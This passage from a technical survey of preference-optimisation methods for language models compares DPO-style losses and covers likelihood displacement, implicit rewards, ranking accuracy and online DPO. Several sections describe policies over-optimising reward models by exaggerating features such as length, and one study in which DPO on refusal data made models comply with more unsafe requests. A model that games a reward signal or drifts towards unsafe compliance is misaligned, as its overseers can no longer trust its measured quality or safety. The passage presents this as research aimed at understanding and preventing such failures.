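The papers that introduced these methods reported conflicting gains. *KTO* (2024) found that KTO matched or beat methods trained on preferences, but also concluded that no single loss is best everywhere. Meng and colleagues found that KTO scored 2 to 7 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their set-ups, while SimPO scored 4 to 6 points above DPO. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because later experiments tuned the methods over wider ranges and obtained different rankings.

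Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments. For chat, they fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations, then trained them on 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs with each of eight losses. For Qwen 2.5 models, they used mathematics problems instead, with about 78,000 examples for fine-tuning and 53,000 pairs. For nearly every loss, they tried at least six values of β with three or four learning rates, but they tried only one learning rate for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. They also gave ORPO a β that multiplies its log-odds. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

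DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between two scores. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise losses, with separate terms that raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's, though Cal-DPO also has a pairwise term. The first two columns of results below show the best length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores for Llama models. The last two show the average accuracy of Qwen 2.5 models on six mathematics benchmarks, whose answers a program can check.

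| Loss | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B, maths | Qwen 14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 5.0 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
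| ASFT | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On Llama 8B, the four pairwise losses are within 1.5 points of one another, with a standard error of about 0.8 on each score. Their order also depends on how many runs are counted. ORPO has the best single run but the lowest average over its three best runs (25.7, against 27.1 for IPO, 27.0 for SimPO and 26.2 for DPO). On Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-adjusted score of all eight losses, whereas Meng and colleagues had found it worse than DPO on both of their Mistral models.

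The pairwise losses lead the pointwise ones by an average of 5.1 points on Llama 8B. Of the 70 ways to label four of the eight losses "pairwise" and the other four "pointwise", only the actual one gives a lead this large. On Llama 3B the lead is only 0.5 points. On an easier task, summarising Reddit posts, models trained with seven of the eight losses beat the reference summaries in 90% to 93% of comparisons, and those trained with ASFT do so in 87%.

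Gorbatovski and colleagues think pointwise losses waste capacity on the average score of each prompt. The derivatives of a pairwise loss sum to zero across a pair, so the loss doesn't push their average score up or down, while a pointwise loss usually does. They tested this on very small networks with artificial data in which some prompts had higher scores overall. A gap in accuracy between the two types appeared at an intermediate network size and disappeared in larger networks. Without the prompt differences, all the losses were equally accurate. The explanation is plausible, but networks with a handful of hidden units provide little evidence about how language models use their capacity.

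Tuning made as much difference as the choice of loss. On Llama 8B, tuning β rather than fixing it at 1 raised ORPO's score by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. The best β for DPO there was 0.003, far below the common default of 0.1. Leaving one method at its default can therefore easily give another a lead of several points.

The reference policy had little effect on the best score each method could reach, but it made training more robust. DPO and IPO lost less quality than the other losses when settings were poorly chosen, and they also did better when the initial fine-tuning used only 1% to 5% of the UltraChat data. With about 10%, every method reached at least 95% of its full-data score.

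KTO was not among the eight losses. The closest of them is APO-Zero, which on paired data is KTO's loss with equal weights and z₀ fixed at zero. APO-Zero's weak result on Llama 8B suggests that KTO is a poor choice when pairs are available, though a proper reference point might help. The experiment did not test data that has only single labels.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) includes KTO alongside DPO, SimPO, ORPO and PPO, but lists only one group of settings for each method. ORPO's learning rate is ten times DPO's, and SimPO's maximum text length is twice that of DPO, ORPO and KTO. Differences between the trained models could come from these settings as easily as from the losses.

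## What training does to probabilities, and how well the policy judges new answers

The DPO losses for pairs and lists compare answers' scores with one another but don't fix the absolute probability of each answer, so a preferred answer can become less likely during training. A policy that ranks its training pairs well may still rank new answers badly.

### How the loss can fall while the preferred answer loses probability

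Suppose the reference policy gives a prompt's preferred answer a probability of 0.30, the rejected answer 0.20, and all other answers combined 0.50. The table shows three policies that training might reach with β = 0.1.

| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
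| P | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.41 | −1.90 | 0.585 |
| Q | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.84 | −0.69 | −3.00 | 0.585 |
| R | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 0.9968 | −4.61 | −6.91 | 0.585 |

The two answers' log-ratios differ by 2.30 in all three policies, so the loss is the same. Only P makes the preferred answer more likely. Q halves that answer's probability, and R hardly ever gives either answer. With PL-DPO, too, every answer in a list can become less likely, including the top one.

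If a prompt had only two possible answers, any probability the rejected one lost would go to the preferred one. With more answers, it can go to any of the others, and no term in the loss function determines which. It may go to paraphrases of the preferred answer, which does little harm, or to answers that are wrong or unsafe. Where it goes depends on how the network's shared weights connect the answers in the dataset to all the others.

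### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

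Researchers had previously attributed the drop in probability to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, or the initial fine-tuning. To test whether any of these was necessary, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The probabilities below are averages over ten runs, measured before training and at the largest drop.

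| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

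The displacement was benign when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but often catastrophic when they had similar ones. Using IPO instead of DPO gave similar results, as did using base models without the initial fine-tuning.

The last step of the network explains this. The model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden representation h, and stores a vector W for each token in its vocabulary. A token's logit is the inner product of its W and h. Training the model to prefer one token over another moves h in the direction W(preferred) − W(rejected), and the tokens whose vectors point most strongly in that direction gain the most. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning.

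In a small invented example of this effect, each token has two coordinates, the first for negation and the second for how everyday the word is. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), which has no negation component. The table shows what happens when h moves by this amount.

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | +2 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
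| Never | (2, −1) | −2 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Yes | (−2, 2) | +4 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

"No" has pulled far ahead of "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained most of all.

For longer answers, the hidden representations at every token matter as well. Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden representations over the preferred answer's tokens and H_l the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

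CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's log-probability. If H_w is (3, 1), a rejected answer with H_l = (2, 2) gives a score of −2, while one with H_l = (−1, 2) gives −11. The derivation assumes that training can move each hidden representation freely, and it sets some coefficients to 1 because they are mostly positive in practice.

These are strong simplifications, so the experimental check matters more than the derivation. Razin and colleagues computed a CHES score for every pair in UltraFeedback, took five groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. In every model, each group with a higher score showed more displacement. Training on pairs with low scores made the preferred answers more likely. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the texts and the similarity of their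 last hidden representations, did not predict displacement.

### When training to refuse makes refusals rarer

Razin and colleagues then looked for harm in a realistic task. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt they used from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse more.

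On the training prompts, the refusal rate instead fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and it fell similarly on held-out prompts. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so most of the training resembled the "No" over "Never" case. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other, and compliant answers became more likely.

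Razin and colleagues propose filtering the data before training. They adjusted the CHES score for length, because the plain score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer, and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest adjusted scores. Most of these pairs had one refusal and one compliant answer. DPO on the filtered data raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the fall in refusal rates, but raised them less.

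Computing the scores takes only one forward pass over the data, but the filter discards most of the pairs. It still worked when Razin and colleagues kept 15% of them, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. A developer whose human comparisons were expensive would therefore lose at least 85% of them. Pairing refusals with compliant answers from the start would avoid much of this waste. Consistent with this, DPO caused no displacement on SORRY-Bench's own human-labelled answers, which came from a varied set of models.

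### The DPO-Positive penalty

Another remedy changes the loss and keeps all the data. Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in *Smaug* (2024), which penalises the policy whenever the preferred answer is less likely than it was under the reference. With h_w for the preferred answer's log-ratio and Δ for the difference between the two log-ratios, the loss is

L = −E[ log σ( β(Δ − λ · max(0, −h_w)) ) ]

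When h_w is zero or positive, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. If h_w is negative, the penalty reduces Δ by λ for each unit h_w is below zero. With λ = 5, the three policies in the first table have these losses.

| Policy | Probability of the preferred answer | DPO loss | DPO-Positive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| P | 0.45 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Q | 0.15 | 0.585 | 0.753 |
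| R | 0.003 | 0.585 | 2.191 |

Q and R now do worse than the untrained model. The gradient also changes. While the preferred answer's probability is below its starting value, the upward push on that answer is 1 + λ times as strong as the downward push on the rejected answer. At λ = 5, it is six times as strong.

The penalty only discourages lowering the probability of the preferred answer. A policy that keeps that probability at 0.30 and cuts the rejected answer's from 0.20 to 0.02 incurs no penalty, but it moves 0.18 of the probability to answers that nobody has compared. If the preferred and rejected answers are both refusals, some of that 0.18 may still go to answers that comply. Razin and colleagues tested a plain supervised term, not this penalty, so their experiment doesn't show how well DPO-Positive would have kept the refusals.

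### What later work adds

Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report DPO driving the probabilities of both answers towards zero, and explores replacing the KL divergence to find losses that prevent this. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the effect on both training and held-out prompts. Like Razin and colleagues, it attributes the effect to pairs of similar answers, which it traces to how developers build datasets. For UltraFeedback, for example, several models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks a winner, so the two answers are often similar.

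*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds a second cause. A DPO step makes an answer more likely if it wins more often than the policy's current scores imply, and less likely if it wins less often. An answer that people prefer in 70% of its comparisons therefore loses probability once the policy's scores give it a 90% chance of winning, even if the answers aren't similar.

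*ACPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards while training vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Under DPO, the preferred answer's reward rose, then fell to about +2, while the rejected answer's reached −25. *ACPO* calls this displacement, but it doesn't meet the original definition, because a positive implicit reward means the preferred answer was still more likely than under the reference model.

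A falling probability can also be harmless. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred answers, so those answers resemble samples from π_ref. The average log-ratio over samples from π_ref is

E[log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

which is zero before training and negative after any change. Typical preferred answers must then lose some log-probability if the policy is to learn anything. In their experiments, the win rate first rose as the preferred answers became less likely, and declined only after a certain point.

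Displacement thus matters more for some tasks than for others. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved chat models, which suggests that displacement is often benign there, because an open question has many good answers. Displacement is more likely to be harmful in mathematics, where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers in which DPO tended to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, and suggests displacement as a possible reason.

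*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that a supervised term largely stopped preferred answers from losing probability, but the study included no otherwise identical run without the term. It also cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. Preventing preferred answers from losing probability is worthwhile where the wrong answers are dangerous, but the evidence that it improves quality in general is weak.

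### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, over-optimisation means that the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its real quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using one reward model in place of human judges and training a second on its labels. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same pattern in the runs that showed how β and training length affect divergence from the reference model.

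In those runs, the researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The smallest model's win rate reached a low peak and began to decline almost at once. The largest model was more resistant to this decline, and with IPO it showed little or none. IPO also kept the divergence lower at the same settings, as expected from its fixed gap, while DPO and SLiC behaved similarly to each other.

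The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RLHF also described these results. It gives quality as

R(d) = d · (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with constants a and b fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). If R measures the gain over the starting model, the gain is gone at 2.72 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. With GPT-4's win rates in place of R, the curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data support a hump but not this particular formula.

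The likely cause is that the comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers. The implicit rewards of all other answers are extrapolated from them. Every policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward, so an error in these rewards changes what the model writes without further training. In theory, answers outside the dataset can gain probability without affecting the loss.

### Growing answers and a charge for length

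Length is the best-known feature that DPO exaggerates. Datasets often favour longer answers, and Park and colleagues (2024) found that DPO amplifies this bias. Answers kept getting longer during training after the win rate had stopped improving. This can happen easily because the implicit reward sums log-ratios over tokens. If each token becomes slightly more likely, with a log-ratio of 0.02, a 100-token answer has a total log-ratio of 2 and a 400-token answer has 8.

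Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues regressed the log-ratios of each model's own answers on the number of tokens to see how far length alone accounts for the implicit reward. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger two, and more when β kept the policy close to its reference. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or one held close to its reference, relies on the simplest feature that separates good answers from bad.

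Park and colleagues' correction subtracts a charge of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. With |y| for an answer's length in tokens, DPO's derivation then gives

L = −E[ log σ( βΔ + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ) ]

Suppose α = 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer. The length term is then 1, so before any training the loss gives the human choice a probability of 0.73. Because length already explains most of the preference, the pair's initial weight in the gradient is 0.27, compared with 0.50 in ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the initial weight is 0.73, so the model learns most from pairs in which people chose the shorter answer.

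SimPO instead handles length by averaging the log-probability over the tokens. Neither approach removes over-optimisation in general, because length is only one of the features that the policy can exaggerate. With Park and colleagues' correction, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had higher length-adjusted win rates, but it did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL divergence, and its quality still fell at high divergence.

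### The implicit reward as a judge of new answers

Developers can use DPO's implicit reward in place of a separate reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward model on the same comparisons, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and measured how often each gave the higher score to the answer that people or GPT-4 had preferred.

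On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the implicit reward and the separate reward model were about equally accurate, with the separate model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from five other datasets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments. Across the five combinations of training and test data, the implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 at worst. It was also less accurate when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the answers.

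A gap of 3 points can affect later training. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO, had it answer new prompts, labelled those answers with either a separate reward model or the implicit reward, and ran DPO again. After the first DPO run, the model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score was 10.09%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.86% with the separate reward model and to 11.13% with the implicit reward, so the gain with the separate model was more than three times as large.

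The difference is puzzling because an implicit reward and a trained reward model can share the same network, data and loss. One suggestion was that the implicit reward is harder to learn, since the policy must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, which Razin co-wrote, tests this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward scored the correct route higher in 99.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 98.0% for a trained reward model, even though the policy never produced a correct route.

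The paper's own explanation is that the implicit reward depends more on exact wording. A trained reward model computes u · h, where h is the hidden representation of the whole answer and u is a vector it learns. If h stays fixed, training on one pair changes the reward of a new answer in proportion to

h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected))

Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden representations, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer also gains probability, even if the two share no words.

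The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and tokens compete. Suppose that at some point in an answer the policy gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Agreed" 0.4 and "No" 0.1, and that the preferred answer has "Yes" there. In the formula for the change in implicit reward, a coefficient determines whether similar hidden representations help or hurt a new answer:

ρ = [1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0] − p(new token) − p(preferred token) + Σ p²

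Here p stands for the probabilities at that point, and the last sum is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. (If the two answers have different preceding text, the formula uses probabilities from both contexts.) A new answer with "Yes" has ρ = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, so it gains. A new answer with "Agreed" means the same but has ρ = −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48, so it loses, and more probable synonyms lose more.

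In a small experiment, researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained four models to prefer agreement. The trained reward model and the implicit reward both ranked the original answers perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases, the reward model was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward was only about 2% accurate. Guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the implicit reward's ranking of the paraphrases.

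The result was weaker on real data. Across six models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, the trained reward model was usually more accurate than the implicit reward when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code, the implicit reward did as well or better. This narrows Lin and colleagues' conclusion, since a change of subject need not favour the trained reward model, and it conflicts with their result on news articles. Developers can use the implicit reward most safely on answers worded like those in the training data.

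### Ranking answers by likelihood

A policy's preference between two answers can be measured by comparing either their implicit rewards or their probabilities under the policy. The two measures can disagree. In the earlier example, the implicit reward ranked the pair correctly although the rejected answer remained about 150 times as probable as the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* uses "ranking accuracy" for the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability, and treats it as the more practical measure because the model generates text from these probabilities.

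By this measure, most of the preference-trained models it tested scored below 60% on common datasets. The table gives results on AlpacaFarm, where several people judged each pair. The ideal is the median score, over a range of β, that a model would get if it exactly optimised the RLHF or DPO objective.

| Model | By likelihood | Ideal | By mean likelihood per token | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
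| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The last two models come from RLHF, so the problem isn't specific to DPO. The scores below 50% partly reflect length, because preferred answers tend to be longer and every extra token lowers an answer's probability. Dividing by length brings the models only slightly above chance. For UltraFeedback's lists of four, a ranking counts as correct in the paper only if all four answers are in order, which a random guess has a 1 in 24 chance of achieving.

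DPO changes these rankings slowly because it starts from those of the reference policy. Let c be the amount by which the reference's log-probability for the rejected answer exceeds that for the preferred one. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once its DPO loss is at or below −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, this threshold falls quickly as c grows.

| Reference's error c | Highest loss at which the ranking is correct |
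|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.313 |
| 20 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

With long answers, an error of 50 is not unusual, and developers normally stop training long before the loss on such a pair approaches 0.007. In a test with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on HH-RLHF, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when the validation loss was at its lowest. Most of the improvement came from larger margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

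A wrong ranking by likelihood doesn't necessarily mean that DPO has failed, because even the exact optimum depends partly on the reference model's likelihoods. Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of what the model writes. In the Pythia experiment, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights were still close to their starting values. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still going down. Accuracy by implicit reward is no better a guide. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found no clear relation between it and the win rate among models of the same size, for any of the three losses they tested.

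## Where the ranked answers come from: fixed lists, reward-model labels and fresh samples

The DPO losses act directly only on the answers in their training data, so the results depend on where those answers come from and who or what ranks them. Developers use five main sources of rankings.

| Source of the ranking | List length | Work to rank K answers | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 to 9 for InstructGPT | At least log₂(K!) comparisons: 5 for four answers, 19 for nine | Disagreement, slips |
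| Forum votes | However many replies a question received | None | Older replies have had more time to collect votes |
| Language model as judge | Often 4 or 5 | Up to K(K − 1)/2 comparisons | Bias towards features such as length, circular verdicts |
| Reward model | Often 5 to 8 | K forward passes | Similar biases, arbitrary order among near-ties |
| Deliberate degradation | Set by the developer | K − 1 rewrites | Flaws in the starting answer, unnatural mistakes |

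### People, judges and reward models

Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* that human rankings are slow and expensive to collect at scale. These rankings are also noisy. The agreement between InstructGPT's labellers corresponds to a reward gap of 1.6 between two answers. If each answer in a list led the next by that gap, the Plackett-Luce model predicts that a labeller would record the true order of four answers 54% of the time, and of nine answers only 17% of the time.

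Some answers have no true order. Blume and colleagues give the example of two captions for a picture of an empty table, one mentioning a bowl of fruit and the other a pitcher of water. Both are wrong, and neither is clearly worse, so forcing a ranking adds noise.

Forum votes provide a way to rank answers at no labelling cost. For *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected almost 10 million entries about programming from StackExchange. They discounted votes by the age of the answer because older answers had had longer to collect them. They note that the most popular answer may not be the most relevant or up to date. In their tests on Llama 2 7B, DPO on lists scored 0.2572 on one preference measure, against 0.2500 for DPO on pairs. DPO on pairs scored higher on a second measure, 0.8125 to 0.8067, so the lists brought no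 clear benefit.

A language model can compare answers in place of people. In one of Blume and colleagues' baselines, the model being trained wrote five captions for each video. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, compared all ten pairs using a correct caption as a reference, and could declare a tie. Another baseline split each caption into separate claims and had the judge check them one by one, which gave a count of errors instead of a vague overall verdict.

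A reward model takes less work because it scores each answer once, as in LiPO's lists of eight, but its biases pass into the policy. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to label answers to everyday requests, and the policy learned to write longer answers because the reward model gave them higher scores. Training on these requests alone also lowered the policy's accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, from 47.4% to 35.0%.

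Labelling answers with a reward model brings back a network that DPO removed from training, but the process still takes less memory and computation than PPO. If the lists are fixed, developers can score every answer once and unload the reward model before training begins, as they can with the reference policy. Fresh samples require the reward model to stay available and the policy to generate text throughout training, so the main remaining advantage over PPO is not needing a value network. Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, need no reward model because a program can score the answers.

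### Ranked caption chains for video

Blume and colleagues avoid the ranking step by writing answers whose order they already know. They train models to describe videos in detail, and each training list starts with an accurate caption, followed by versions that each add one more error.

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, writes a detailed caption from the video and its human-written captions.
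2. A program works out which types of error would fit the caption and picks one at random.
3. Claude rewrites the caption to include that error, keeping the rest of the wording and any earlier errors. It may decline if the error doesn't fit.
4. The process repeats with the new caption.

The caption in place k therefore has k − 1 added errors. All the captions in a chain have similar wording and length, so a model can't learn the order from length alone. People inspected 100 chains and found 89 in the right order. Eight of the 11 failures came from mistakes in the original caption and three from the rewriting.

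The researchers made 8,000 training chains from each of two video collections, MSR-VTT and PE-Video. They trained two vision-language models, PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on these chains using PL-DPO with β = 0.3. They also added a small supervised loss on the correct caption, because without it the models lost their ability to write captions.

They compared PL-DPO with three baselines. Supervised fine-tuning used only the correct captions, and pairwise DPO used the top two captions in each chain. Multi-preference optimisation (MPO) compared the top caption with all the others without ranking the others, much like the one-winner loss. Claude scored the trained models' captions from one to ten, and the table shows the relevance scores, which cover factual accuracy.

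| Training | PerceptionLM, MSR-VTT | PerceptionLM, PE-Video | Qwen, MSR-VTT | Qwen, PE-Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.29 | 6.72 | 6.73 | 6.74 |
| Supervised | 6.44 | 6.35 | 7.13 | 7.31 |
| Pairwise DPO | 7.29 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 7.33 |
| MPO | 7.31 | 7.57 | 7.11 | 7.35 |
| PL-DPO | 7.38 | 7.67 | 7.21 | 7.46 |

PL-DPO came first in every column, but only by about a tenth of a point. It also came first on relevance with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, so Claude's double role as writer and judge doesn't explain the result.

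Human judges compared PerceptionLM's captions for 100 videos. They preferred PL-DPO to pairwise DPO in 56% of cases and to MPO in 53%. With so few videos the standard error is about 5 points, so neither result rules out a tie. PL-DPO's share rose to 61% against pairwise DPO and 60% against MPO when those two methods were trained on captions with separate errors instead of chains. The chains therefore seem to have helped about as much as the ranking loss.

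The DPO baseline was also weak, since the top two captions differ by a single error and the model never saw a badly wrong caption. Blume and colleagues didn't test all-pairs DPO, but they did test RankNet, an all-pairs logistic loss without a reference policy. It scored 4.91 for relevance, against 5.27 for PL-DPO, though they think the missing reference policy may explain the gap. The study is better evidence for training on whole chains than for choosing the Plackett-Luce loss over an all-pairs loss.

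The benefit also depended on training the part of the network that processes the video. With that part frozen, Qwen scored 7.34 on PE-Video after PL-DPO and 7.33 after pairwise DPO. Longer chains helped both models. On VDC, an existing captioning benchmark, PerceptionLM again did best with PL-DPO, but Qwen's results were nearly the same with every method.

### Keeping only the best and worst answers

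Developers who sample K answers to a prompt often run pairwise DPO on only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Lanchantin and colleagues did this for their everyday requests because it was simple and stable. Training then uses only two answers per prompt, but the policy still has to write all K and the reward model still has to score them.

The shortcut also reduces random labelling errors. If answers' true quality and reward-model scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7, the reward model would put 25% of random pairs in the wrong order, but only about 4% of pairs of the best and worst of eight answers.

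Selecting the highest- and lowest-scoring answers doesn't correct systematic errors in the reward model. If the model gives higher scores to long answers, the longest of eight has a good chance of becoming the winner, so this selection can strengthen the bias. It also discards any training signal from the middle answers.

Some evidence suggests that DPO works better when the paired answers differ widely in quality. In Tang and Feng's experiments with Llama 3, DPO on the best and worst of five answers beat DPO on pairs made from the top two.

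Lanchantin and colleagues tested the opposite approach on mathematics problems, pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and averaging the DPO losses. This worked no better than choosing one correct and one incorrect answer at random. However, a program had marked the answers only as right or wrong, so the extra pairs contained no finer ranking. The result therefore doesn't contradict the gains from longer lists in experiments with graded scores.

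### Online and iterative DPO

Offline DPO trains on answers collected beforehand. Online DPO applies the same loss to answers from the current policy:

1. The policy writes K answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model, judge or program scores them.
3. The training code forms a pair or a ranked list, and skips any prompt whose answers all have the same score.
4. It computes the DPO loss and updates the policy.
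5. The updated policy writes the next batch of answers.

Developers can also wait longer between updates to the copy of the policy that writes the answers. Lanchantin and colleagues call this semi-online training and write s for the number of training steps between updates. Fully online training has s = 1, and offline training never updates the copy. In iterative DPO, the policy usually trains on a whole dataset before generating a new one. A larger s lets developers generate many answers in parallel, but the answers are slightly outdated.

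The reference policy can stay fixed or move along with the copy that writes the answers. If it moves, the KL constraint loosens with every round. Suppose each round reaches the exact optimum for the same reward. Each one then multiplies the policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), apart from normalisation, so after n rounds

πₙ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(n · r(x, y)/β)

This is the optimum for a single round with β/n. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 can therefore move the model as far from the original as one round at β = 0.01.

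Fresh samples let training correct mistakes that fixed data can't reveal. In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, one policy reached a lower DPO loss while giving 84% of its probability to answers outside the pair. An offline loss is computed only on the answers in the dataset, so Calandriello and colleagues warn that offline training can produce a bad policy with a low loss. Sampling from the policy in the example would usually produce one of the answers outside the pair. If that answer were worse than the preferred one, it would be ranked lower and the loss would push its probability down.

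This works best for common mistakes. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has only a 0.8% chance of appearing among eight samples. Sampling also cannot find a good answer that the policy practically never writes, whereas a fixed dataset can include one from a person or a stronger model.

Using fresh samples doesn't change the ideal optimum if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. At the RLHF optimum, the implicit rewards predict the right preference rate for every pair, so the average gradient is zero whichever answers the policy samples. Calandriello and colleagues prove that this optimum is a stationary point of online DPO.

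When preferences don't fit the preference model, no policy can match them for every pair, and the sampling distribution determines which mismatches affect the loss most. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO still has a single optimum for each fixed sampling distribution and reference policy, though this optimum generally has no explicit formula.

Fresh samples change IPO's objective. Offline IPO trains the policy to beat the answers in the dataset, while online IPO trains it to beat its own answers. Calandriello and colleagues show that online IPO's optimum is a Nash equilibrium, where the policy is the best response to itself once the KL penalty is included.

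### Offline and online data compared

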